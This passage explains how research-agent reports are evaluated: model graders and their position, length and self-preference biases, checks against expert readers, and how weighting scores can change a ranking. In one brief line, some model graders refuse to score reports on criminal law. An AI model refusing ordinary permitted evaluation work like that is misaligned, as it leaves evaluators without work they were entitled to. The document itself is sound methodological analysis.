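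Evaluators still need an expert to find flaws that nobody anticipated, decide whether conflicting sources were reconciled correctly, and judge what matters most. For a report on buses, a transit specialist could do part of this work in advance by writing criteria for the conflicts and conditions that any good report must handle. The specialist should then read the highest-scoring reports in full, because the scores won't reflect any conflict the criteria missed.

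## Using a language model as the grader

A transit specialist can read a few bus reports in full, but not every report from every new version of an agent. Wang and colleagues used two model graders in *RubricAtlas*, and each made more than 81,000 yes-or-no decisions. At one minute per decision, a person would need about 1,350 hours to make that many, or around eight months of full-time work. Most report benchmarks therefore use a model grader, even when experts wrote the criteria.

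A model's grades can also depend on things that have little to do with quality, such as a report's length, which model wrote it, or whether it appears before or after the report it is compared with. Evaluators can limit some of these effects when they set up the grader and test for the rest.

### Setting up the grader

An evaluator can give the grader one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly grades each criterion separately to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. For example, a grader that likes the clear writing in a bus report might also pass its weak cost comparison. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier experiments on essays and instruction following suggest separate grading tends to bring model graders closer to human ones. On the same kinds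 of task, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that more complex criteria tended to lower agreement with people, so criteria that combine several requirements are usually better split.

Grading each criterion separately takes more computation because the model has to process the report again each time. In ResearchRubrics, Gemini's reports averaged about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a rubric has about 26 criteria, so grading one report this way means processing more than 300,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues compromised by grading related criteria together.

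The evaluator also has to choose between scoring each report alone and comparing it with another. Scores for single reports tend to bunch together. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, GPT-4o scored four agents from 0 to 4 on five qualities and had to justify each score in writing. All 20 averages fell between 2.93 and 3.80. A comparison forces the grader to distinguish between reports, but the order in which it sees them can affect the result, and comparing tends to increase a model's bias towards its own writing. With yes-or-no criteria, the grader doesn't have to compare reports or decide what separates a 3 from a 4.

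*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* notes that graders often miss repetition when they assess a whole report at once, so it has the grader compare paragraphs two at a time. Because a report with 40 paragraphs has 780 possible pairs, the test uses at most 30 pairs per report.

Requiring evidence for each decision makes the grader's mistakes easier to find. Wang and colleagues divided each report into numbered passages. The grader selects the numbers of the relevant passages, and a program retrieves their exact text, so the grader cannot invent a quotation. It must cite passages for every "yes" and give a reason for every "no", and it may not fill gaps from its own knowledge. The method's weakness is that a report loses credit if the grader overlooks a relevant passage.

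### How well graders judge long reports

Most tests of model graders use answers of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which has 1,966 outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including 840 research reports. People with relevant expertise had judged every output.

Two hundred of these reports come from DeepResearch Bench and are in Chinese. Three experts scored them on the same four dimensions as RACE. Chen and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 40 tasks, in Chinese or English, and collected the other 640 reports by giving every version to four systems. One version of each task contained misleading signals of authority and hidden logical flaws. Two annotators scored each of these 640 reports on logical structure, presentation and bias, and a third helped when the two disagreed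 widely.

The researchers tested seven models as graders, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. For each pair of reports on the same task, they checked whether the grader's scores favored the same report as the experts' scores did. The table shows the average share of correct pairs for the eight graders:

| What the grader received besides the task and report | 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench | 640 new reports |
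|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 41.8% |
| A rubric | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| Reference material | 62.7% | 42.1% |
| Both | 70.3% | 46.6% |

For research reports, a rubric helped more than a reference, and adding a reference to the rubric didn't help further. The eight graders judged 38% to 64% of the DeepResearch Bench pairs correctly without a rubric and 69% to 72% with one, so the rubric made more difference on these reports than the choice of model. References helped most on a different LongJudgeBench task, checking whether a final answer was correct, where they raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%.

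A grader can score below 50% and still do better than guessing, because giving two reports the same score counts as an error unless the experts also tied them. For example, without a rubric or reference, Qwen3-Max was right about only 42.8% of pairs among the new reports, but its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.27 with the experts' rankings, which is better than chance.

Across all the kinds of writing in LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-Max with references scored highest, at 67.4%. Extended reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Qwen3-32B's average on the new reports from 38.0% to 46.4% but lowered its overall average from 57.6% to 52.5%. Newer models may do better.

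Some errors came from mistaking broad coverage for a useful answer. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, Qwen3-Max confused two technologies with similar names and gave 8.85 to a report about the wrong one. The human score for that report was 5.37.

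Some reports were also too long for the model to process along with their references and rubrics, and some graders refused to score reports on criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted these cases as wrong. Graders generally did worse on the longer reports in the new set, but on reports from DeepResearch Bench the strongest graders were most accurate in the second-shortest quarter, so length alone did not determine accuracy.

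### Order effects

If a grader compares two reports in both orders and picks the first one each time, its choice depends on position. A grader that chose at random would pick the same position both times, whether first or second, for about half of all pairs.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four graders on summaries of 200 news articles. When the graders had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed the choice for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and whether the article came before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader more often favored the summary next to the article, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model always prefers whatever comes first.

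The researchers suggest that graders choose by position when they cannot tell which summary is better. This would explain why letting graders answer "equal" and having them judge each criterion before choosing helped. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

These summaries were short and similar to each other, so order might matter less for research reports of clearly different quality. But order also affects the grading of long texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of paired texts, the graders chose the same position both times for 21% to 56% of medical review pairs and 11% to 79% of creative writing pairs. An evaluator who compares reports should run every pair in both orders and treat contradictory choices as a tie.

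### Length and padding

Longer reports often score higher, but this may be because they are better. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini's and OpenAI's reports, and a lower one for Perplexity's much shorter reports. Even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The researchers argue that longer reports do better partly because they meet more criteria. They say that separating this effect from a bias towards length would require varying the length while keeping the information the same.

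*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* found no straight-line relation between length and overall quality:

| Agent | Average length in tokens | Overall quality (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.07 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.54 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.28 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 2.93 |

Gemini came second for comprehensiveness and insight, so the paper suggests its low score may have come from the grader penalizing its reports for being very long. But they were also the most repetitive and least coherent, which could explain the score without any bias.

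Wang and colleagues found that completeness scores rose with length, by 9.2 points per log unit when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the grader and 5.7 points when GPT-6-luna was. A log unit means multiplying the length by about 2.7, so

expected gain = points per log unit × ln(new length / old length)

A report that is 40% longer should therefore score 3.1 points higher with DeepSeek (9.2 × ln 1.4) and 1.9 points higher with GPT.

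The researchers then made 30 reports 40% longer, either by adding text from an unrelated kind of research or by repeating paragraphs. They compared the results with new grades for the unchanged reports:

| Change in score, with 95% range | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text added | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Paragraphs repeated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |
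| Expected from the relation with length | +3.1 | +1.9 |

DeepSeek scored the unchanged reports 2.5 points lower when it graded them a second time. Without this regrading, padding would have seemed to lower DeepSeek's scores.

These findings are compatible if graders mainly reward what the extra text contains. A longer report often covers more of the required analyses, which earn credit on a checklist, while padding adds none. An overall quality score may not rise with length because it also depends on organization and repetition. The four agents in the table above also differ in much more than report length, so comparing their averages cannot isolate its effect.

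With only 30 reports, the padding test can exclude a bias above about 3 points but not a smaller one. The 1.9-point gain expected for GPT lies within both of its ranges. Wang and colleagues also did not test text that stays on topic but says nothing new, such as another paragraph about why bus charging is important. Such text is probably harder for a grader to recognize as padding than unrelated text.

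*Judging the Judges* (2026) used two tests to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. Each grader compared an answer with a longer version that added no substance, then with a shortened version that left things out. A grader biased only towards length would choose the longer text both times. Three of the five graders tended to favor the expanded version, while Claude slightly favored the original. These four graders nearly always preferred the complete answer to the shortened one, so they detected missing content even if they were also biased towards length.

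Bias towards length may be stronger in direct comparisons. When Zarei and colleagues had a grader compare pairs of news summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the grader chose a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the longer summaries may have contained more useful facts, so bias may not explain all of the 74%.

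Correcting for length can also change a close ranking. In *RubricAtlas*, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first when Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores statistically for length. But when they compared only reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other, Claude won 52% of its comparisons and GLM-5.3 won 60%. Neither correction is clearly right, because removing the effect of length can remove credit for useful content.

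### Deleted analyses and a second grader

A good grader should lower a report's score when the report loses something important. Wang and colleagues deleted every passage that answered one analytical question and regraded the whole report. In 27 such tests, the average score for the affected question fell from 64% to 21% with DeepSeek as the grader and from 57% to 19% with GPT. The median reductions were 71% and 83%, respectively.

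Scores for questions that did not rely on the deleted text changed about as much as they did when the graders rescored an unchanged report. The graders were therefore responding to the missing analysis, not simply penalizing a shorter report. But the score for the question that did rely on the deleted text failed to fall in 7 of the 27 tests with DeepSeek and 5 with GPT. Some of those answers may already have scored too low to drop much further.

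GPT was also the stricter grader, scoring reports 8.0 points lower on average than DeepSeek, but the two ranked the ten agents similarly, with 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order (tau = 0.87). Scores are comparable only when they come from the same grader. Claude ranked first under GPT with 50.6 points and Kimi K3 ranked eighth under DeepSeek with 50.5, so comparing those two scores would suggest that the agents were equally good.

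Small differences in score need caution even then. Of the 36 pairs of agents that were more than one point apart when DeepSeek graded them, one reversed order when GPT was the grader. None of the 28 pairs more than two points apart did.

Graders may agree least on the best reports. *Autorubric* (2026) compared verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on reports from three systems. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying a rubric made model graders agree more with each other but not with people.

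A single grader's scores also vary. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek grade 100 reports again, with slightly different instructions, and estimated a typical error of 4.1 points for one report. If errors are independent, the error in an average over 98 tasks is 4.1 / √98, or about 0.4 points. But averaging doesn't remove a shift that affects every report, such as the 2.5-point drop in the padding test.

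### Self-preference

A model may also grade its own writing too generously. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this for 12 models with the ratio

self-preference = rate of wrong passes for the model's own answers / rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

If a grader wrongly passes 6% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 4% of the criteria that others' answers fail, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. General leniency does not raise the ratio because it affects both rates.

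On the health questions in HealthBench, six of the 12 graders clearly favored their own answers, and four graded their own more harshly. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54, and gave itself a relative advantage of about 4 points out of 100. The standard behind these results is imperfect because the researchers used a majority vote of five models instead of expert verdicts.

Objective criteria did not remove the bias. On programming tasks, where tests had established whether the code worked, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own. Such errors were rare, since it judged 97% of all tests correctly. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5's failures were harder to spot, but a large bias remained in most comparisons of similarly difficult cases.

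In another test, self-preference was much stronger when models compared two answers than when they applied criteria to one. At the level of individual criteria, it was slightly stronger when models graded the criteria one at a time. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Pombal and colleagues did not test research reports, but *RubricAtlas* offers some evidence on them because DeepSeek was both a grader and one of the ten agents. Wang and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek's reports scored unusually well when DeepSeek graded them rather than GPT. They adjusted for length because DeepSeek's scores, relative to GPT's, were higher for agents that wrote longer reports. The remaining advantage was 0.4 points, with a 95% range from −1.4 to 2.1. The test found no clear self-preference, but it could not rule out a bias of about two points,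 which is enough to change the order of closely ranked agents.

### Testing a grader before using it

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests graders with edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not. Both kinds are necessary because a grader that rejects everything will catch every planted error, and one that never changes its verdict will pass every test that only adds padding.

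An evaluator can apply the same principle to a sample of about 30 reports, including some from the strongest agents:

1. Grade every report several times with the same settings. The variation between runs shows how large a difference must be before it means anything. If the grader compares reports, include both orders.
2. Grade the same reports with a model from another company. Compare the rankings and the individual verdicts, and read the cited passages wherever the graders disagree. If an agent uses the same model as one of the graders, check whether it does better with that grader.
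3. Delete one analysis from each report, such as everything about chargers in the bus report. The score for that analysis should fall, while unrelated scores should change no more than they do between repeat runs.
4. Pad the reports with irrelevant text, repeated paragraphs and on-topic sentences that add nothing, using a separate copy for each. Compare the scores with those from the repeat runs. A sample of 30 can miss a gain of 2 or 3 points. Using 120 reports would make the uncertainty ranges about half as wide.
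5. Plant errors one at a time. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple edits that a program can make, such as changing numbers, removing names or shuffling sentences. In the bus report, the evaluator could change the winter range from 150 miles to 250, or swap the manufacturer's payback estimate with the transit agency's. If the rubric does not contain the correct figure, repeat this test with web search, as in *DREAM*, to see whether the grader needs it.

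## Testing the evaluation against expert readers

Evaluators have experts judge some of the reports a benchmark has scored, then compare the experts' judgments with the scores. This comparison, which researchers call meta-evaluation, tests whether the highest-scoring reports are the ones a knowledgeable reader would choose. Deleting passages and planting errors can't answer that question, because those changes only test whether a grader notices them.

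The experts usually read two or more reports on the same question, without knowing which system wrote each one, and choose the better report. The evaluator then counts how often the benchmark's scores favor the same report. At least two experts should judge each pair, because how often they agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from a benchmark. If two transit specialists choose the same bus report only 70% of the time, a model grader can't be expected to match either of them 95% of the time.

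### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested a benchmark from their own employer, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. ScholarQA-CS2, one of the four long-form benchmarks in the DR Tulu experiments, has 200 questions from real users about computer science. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each report on four measures, and the score is their average:

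- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers. A model compiles the list of points for each question from a pool of reports.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. The researchers added it because they found that agents stray off topic more often than they invent things.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they are attached to.
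- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The researchers hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, and used three designs:

| Design | Questions | What the experts did | Pairs of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Assigned at random, with two experts for each | Ranked three reports | 600 |
| Near-expert | Chosen by four of the experts as close to their own field | Graded three reports on the four measures, then ranked them | 60 |
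| Deep-expert | Written by all five experts about topics they knew intimately | The same | 75 |

Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, and grading them as well took 90, which helps explain why the last two designs are so small. Experts could declare ties, so the researchers also treated two benchmark scores as tied if they were close enough. They chose the cutoff so that the benchmark produced about as many ties as the experts did.

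In the random design, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark matched the experts on 51.6%. The benchmark agreed with experts almost as often as they agreed with each other, but both rates were low. Guessing would match about a third of the time if the three possible verdicts were equally common.

Disagreements between the experts do not explain all of the benchmark's errors. When both experts gave the same verdict on a pair, the benchmark matched them only 62.4% of the time. Using five other models as graders made little difference, with overall agreement ranging from 51.5% to 57.1%.

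The experts' 55.0% agreement also depends on a strict rule about ties. If one expert called a pair a tie and the other chose a winner, the researchers counted a disagreement. They report that giving these half-ties half credit raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit can't raise it that far. Even if all of the remaining 45.0% of pairs were half-ties, it would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The published figure fits full credit, which would mean that 27.9% of pairs were half-ties and the experts chose opposite winners on the other 17.1%. With half credit, agreement would then be about 69%.

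On that reading, the experts rarely contradicted each other outright. More often they disagreed about whether one report was enough better than the other to count as the winner. Comparing 82.9% with the benchmark's 51.6% would be unfair because the benchmark's figure follows the strict rule.

### How a ranking can be right when many verdicts are wrong

Hwang and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau between the benchmark and the experts. It was 0.25 at report level and 0.40 at system level, where they first averaged each system's results.

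A small example shows how the two levels can come apart. Suppose agents A and B each write a report on 20 questions, and an expert and a model grader both choose a winner for every question:

| | Grader prefers A | Grader prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prefers A | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Expert prefers B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The expert prefers agent A's report on 14 of the 20 questions and the grader prefers it on 12, so a buyer who used the grader would choose the right agent. But the grader picks the expert's winner on only 12 questions (9 where both chose A and 3 where both chose B), so someone who used it to choose between two particular reports would be wrong 40% of the time. The report-level tau is (12 − 8) / 20, or 0.2, even though the grader ranks the two agents correctly.

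The ranking stays the same because five of the grader's errors favor B and three favor A, so most of them cancel. If the grader instead overrated B's style and all eight errors favored B, it would still agree with the expert on 12 questions, but it would prefer B by 14 to 6, reversing the ranking. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so the evaluator also has to check whether the errors favor a particular system.

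### How one system's reports distorted the result

In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, many of the disagreements did involve a particular system. These are the final rankings:

| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA (Allen Institute) | 1 | 1 |
| Scholar QA with a small trained model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

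The benchmark's and the experts' rankings disagree on four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those pairs include Elicit. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and the benchmark's agreement with the experts on individual pairs rises from 51.6% to 58.9%. (Four disagreements in 15 pairs give a tau of 7/15, or 0.47. The reported 0.40 may be an average over the benchmark's two sets of questions.)

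The researchers suspect that they partly caused this problem by converting every report to the same format. They did this so that experts could not recognize a system by its style or favor it for its appearance. The conversion may have harmed Elicit's reports more than the others. The benchmark's four measures ignore layout, so any damage would not have lowered Elicit's benchmark scores. Experts also often found Elicit's claims confusing when they checked citations, so its reports may have been hard to follow for reasons besides formatting.

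If Elicit's users see a clearer report than the experts did, its fifth-place ranking does not fairly reflect the product's quality. An evaluator who needs to hide the systems' identities could first show some experts a few reports in both the original and new formats, to see whether the change affects their opinion.

### Checking the four measures separately

Agreement with experts' overall rankings is a poor test of whether each measure captures what it is meant to. In the near-expert design, the benchmark's answer recall matched the experts' overall rankings on only 25.0% of pairs, but it matched their ratings of how completely a report answered the question on 58.3%. The experts also weighed other qualities when they ranked the reports, so a developer who saw only the first figure might discard a measure that works tolerably well.

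The experts weighed those qualities differently. One expert's rankings mostly followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance, so no single set of weights could match both.

Citation scores were harder to compare because each expert had picked five to eight central claims to check, while the grader chose its own. Hwang and colleagues therefore had 15 researchers judge 80 claims that the grader had also judged. The researchers agreed with the grader in 69% of cases on whether a claim had full support, and in 75% on whether a single citation backed its claim. The grader was usually more lenient. In 85% of disagreements, it accepted a claim as fully supported that the researcher had rejected.

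The researchers also had experts compare the benchmark's automatic lists of necessary points with two alternatives. The automatic lists won 70% of their comparisons, lists that a model wrote from memory won 40%, and lists written by people won 28%. The test covered only one set of human-written lists, but it suggests that criteria are not necessarily better because a person wrote them.

### When the experts know more

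The benchmark's overall score matched the experts' rankings on 65.0% of pairs in the near-expert design but only 57.3% in the deep-expert design. One would expect the reverse, since better experts should make fewer mistakes and therefore agree more with a good benchmark.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model can judge a report roughly as a researcher with general knowledge of the field would, but not as a specialist would. The citation results fit this conclusion. Agreement on citation recall fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, and the researchers suggest that specialists had firmer expectations about how fully a source should support a claim. Agreement on relevance rose from 43.3% to 54.7%, perhaps because specialists can more easily tell a digression from necessary background.

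In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the grader had disagreed about relevance, and saw the grader's reasons where available. Near-experts and deep experts both stood by their own verdict about 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to adopt the grader's verdict, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion. An evaluator should therefore collect the experts' verdicts before showing them the grader's reasons, because those reasons may sway them.

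The drop in overall agreement, from 39 matches out of 60 to 43 out of 75, could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect differences between the designs other than expertise. The deep-expert design had new questions and an extra expert, and it replaced Elicit, which the researchers could no longer access, with another system, Falcon. Removing Elicit should have raised agreement, so expertise could have a larger effect than the figures suggest, but Falcon may have caused other problems.

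Near-experts may be the right standard for a benchmark meant to represent general readers. The bus report has both general and specialist readers. A council member would want clear advice and convincing reasons, while a transit specialist would also know that a range test on a flat road is a poor guide to a bus's range in a hilly city.

### Why few or very unequal systems inflate agreement

The choice of systems can change an agreement rate more than the choice of grader does. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their results for different subsets of the six systems, using the same experts and grader:

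| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Benchmark with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

If one bus report answers the council's question and the other barely mentions buses, almost any grader will choose the right one. A test with many such pairs produces a high agreement rate but gives little evidence of whether the benchmark can separate two good agents. For choosing between the leading agents in this study, the relevant figure is 43.4% rather than 83.7%.

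When an evaluation ranks only a few systems, it is also more likely to match the experts' ranking by chance. A random ranking matches half the time with two systems, one time in six with three, and one time in 720 with six. A perfect tau over three systems is therefore weak evidence, however many reports went into it.

Hwang and colleagues also collected figures from other evaluations, including one for OpenScholar, an earlier system that answers questions from scientific papers:

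| Evaluation | Systems | Experts with each other | Evaluation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | Kappa of 0.87 | Kappa of 0.72 |

We can't rank the evaluations by quality from these figures, because the systems, questions and rules for ties all differ. The level of agreement also doesn't depend only on the number of systems compared. DeepResearchGym reports high agreement over seven systems, while OpenScholar reports low agreement over three.

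### What the experts' agreement means in DEER

For *DEER*, the benchmark with the 101-item checklist, Han and colleagues had two experts in the relevant field rate each of 45 reports. The two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.81. The researchers then had five models grade the same reports, and gave them more help at each stage:

| What the grader used | Correlation with experts | Same choice as experts in a pair | Agreement among the five graders |
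|---|---|---|---|
| Its overall impression | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Added: general dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Added: the 101-item checklist | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Added: expert guidance for the task | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two experts with each other | 0.81 | 79% | |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for numerical scores from several graders.

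Giving the graders a description of what a competent report on the particular subject should contain raised their agreement with the experts, while splitting the dimensions into 101 items did not. The description also made the choice of model matter less, since the standard deviation of the five graders' correlations fell to 0.06, from 0.16 when they graded on overall impressions. The improvement probably did not come from longer instructions, because the 101 items had not helped and criteria expanded by a model had lowered agreement in ResearchRubrics.

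Adding general dimensions moved the graders slightly closer to the experts but further from each other.

In the fourth row, the graders matched the experts' choices more often (84%) than the experts matched each other (79%). This can happen even if a model is not a better judge than an expert, because the average of two experts' ratings is less erratic than either rating alone and so can be easier to match. The graders' ratings still correlated less with the experts' ratings (0.73) than the experts' ratings did with each other (0.81).

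### LifeSearch and CompareDR

*LifeSearch* tested its benchmark at two levels. In the first test, two or three experts applied 402 criteria to 20 reports. They agreed well (an average kappa of 0.715) and settled their 65 disagreements by discussion. The best of 11 grader setups, Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning, matched the experts' final verdicts 84.25% of the time. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy, as Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict in three runs on 99.0% of criteria but was right on only 75.6%.

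For the other test, annotators ranked whole reports from seven agents on 30 tasks, 210 reports in all. The annotators' overall ranking of the agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the benchmark's. (Spearman's measure compares the ranks themselves instead of counting pairs. Kendall's tau was 0.81.)

This is much higher than the 0.40 for ScholarQA-CS2, but the seven agents also had quite unequal scores. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1%, while the other five scored between 37.1% and 45.8%. Both rankings put the top two in the same order and ahead of the rest, which accounts for 11 of the 21 pairs. Among the other five agents, the rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, for a tau of 0.6. Even that value is uncertain with so few agents. The ranking study also gives only system-level figures, so it doesn't show how often the benchmark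 picks the better of two reports.

*CompareDR* tests its evaluator on individual pairs of reports. The evaluator checks each report against separate criteria, then compares the two reports' analyses. It matched a human reviewer's judgment on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86%, with a 95% range of 78% to 94%. All 69 matches were among the 73 pairs where the reviewer preferred one report, and the evaluator missed all seven pairs the reviewer called ties. Only one reviewer, a member of the project team, judged the pairs, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

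Much of this success seems to come from the model and the choice of pairs. When the researchers asked the same model, GPT-5.5, just to compare the two full reports, it matched the reviewer on 67 pairs, two fewer than the full evaluator. When they scored each report by the rules of the benchmark its task came from, the results matched the reviewer on 51 pairs. The full evaluator agreed with the reviewer only 59% of the time on which report had better evidence, compared with 79% on which had better reasoning.

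The researchers also had a model edit 40 reports to make them better, worse, or different but equally good, and people confirmed the effects of the edits. With DeepSeek as its grader, the evaluator recognized 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 declines. A developer who used it to check each new version of an agent could miss about half of the changes that made reports worse. The evaluator may be less accurate on other reports, because the researchers used these same 40 to choose the cutoff for "equally good".

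### Blind comparison with professionals' work

Experts can also judge an agent's work without a model grader. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations, industry experts compared each model's output with a professional's, without being told which was which. The outputs include documents, spreadsheets and presentations as well as reports. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the time, and the experts judged 47.6% of its outputs as good as or better than the professional's.

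Scores have since risen sharply. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which SiliconANGLE (2026) called a record, and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI left the test out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. This difference hardly matters for a score of 84.9%, but it mattered when the best score was 47.6%, close to the 50% mark.

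The comparisons were also not fully blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The researchers left these signs in to avoid altering the work. Hwang and colleagues did alter the reports to remove such signs, which may have damaged Elicit's.

An overall score can also hide large differences between kinds of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the output was a PDF but 14% when it was plain text. The tasks also differed between formats, so formatting may not explain the gap. Still, someone who wants a written report should ask for the score on similar documents.

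Newer versions of the test measure somewhat different things. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with each other instead of with professionals and rates them using Elo, a system borrowed from chess. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) keeps the professionals' work but has a model choose the winner. Three model graders agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of pairs, but this doesn't show how often they would agree with an expert.

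A document can also beat a professional's without being good enough to use, so buyers need to know which of the two a test measures. Former consultants graded responses to the consulting tasks of Asthana and colleagues, and only 13% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were acceptable. Its successor scored 80.3% on GDPval. The two results are compatible because the consulting tasks contained deliberate traps.

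### Readers who act on a report

In all of these studies, experts rated or compared work, but nobody had to use it to make a decision. Some benchmarks come closer to testing this by grading usefulness. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), for example, measures the share of a report's answers that are highly "actionable". But this is still a judgment about the text, so a confident recommendation to buy electric buses could score well and lead the council to expect savings it won't get.

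An evaluator could test this more directly by giving readers a report and a decision to make. In the bus example, the evaluator would randomly give each council member one of two agents' reports. Each member would say which routes should get electric buses, whether the city would save money, and what could change the answer. A transit specialist would decide beforehand which answers the evidence supports. The evaluator could also plant an error in some copies, such as a winter range of 250 miles instead of 150, and count how many readers noticed it before deciding.

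Such a test needs more people than a rating study. An evaluator would need about 80 readers for each report to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of readers who decide well. Few cities have that many council members, so the evaluator would probably have to recruit people with similar experience. Repeating the test with other questions would also be wise, because one good report on buses is weak evidence of how good an agent's next report will be.

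## Combining the scores and reading the result

An evaluation usually produces several scores for each agent, such as scores for completeness, factual accuracy and synthesis. Buyers want a ranking, so most benchmarks combine these scores into a total. The formula used can determine which agent ranks first.

### How the weights can pick the winner

Suppose a benchmark gives two agents these scores:

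| | Completeness | Factual accuracy | Synthesis | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 70 | 50 | 66.7 | 73 |
| Agent B | 65 | 95 | 60 | 73.3 | 67 |

B leads by 6.7 points with equal weights, but A leads by 6 points with the other set of weights, even though neither report has changed. A leads whenever completeness has more than about 54% of the weight and factual accuracy and synthesis split the rest equally.

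An evaluator can end up with lopsided weights by accident. If a rubric has 70 criteria about coverage, 10 about accuracy and 20 about synthesis, each worth one point, then coverage gets 70% of the weight and accuracy gets 10%, even if the evaluator thinks accuracy matters most.

An average also lets an agent make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. Agent A gets three claims in ten wrong, which would make a bus report dangerous to rely on however many topics it covered. A minimum standard prevents this. If an agent needs 90% for factual accuracy, A doesn't qualify. But the result then depends on where the evaluator sets the minimum. At 65% both agents qualify, and if the evaluator ranks them by the average of their other two scores, A wins by 65 to 62.5 even though B is much more accurate.

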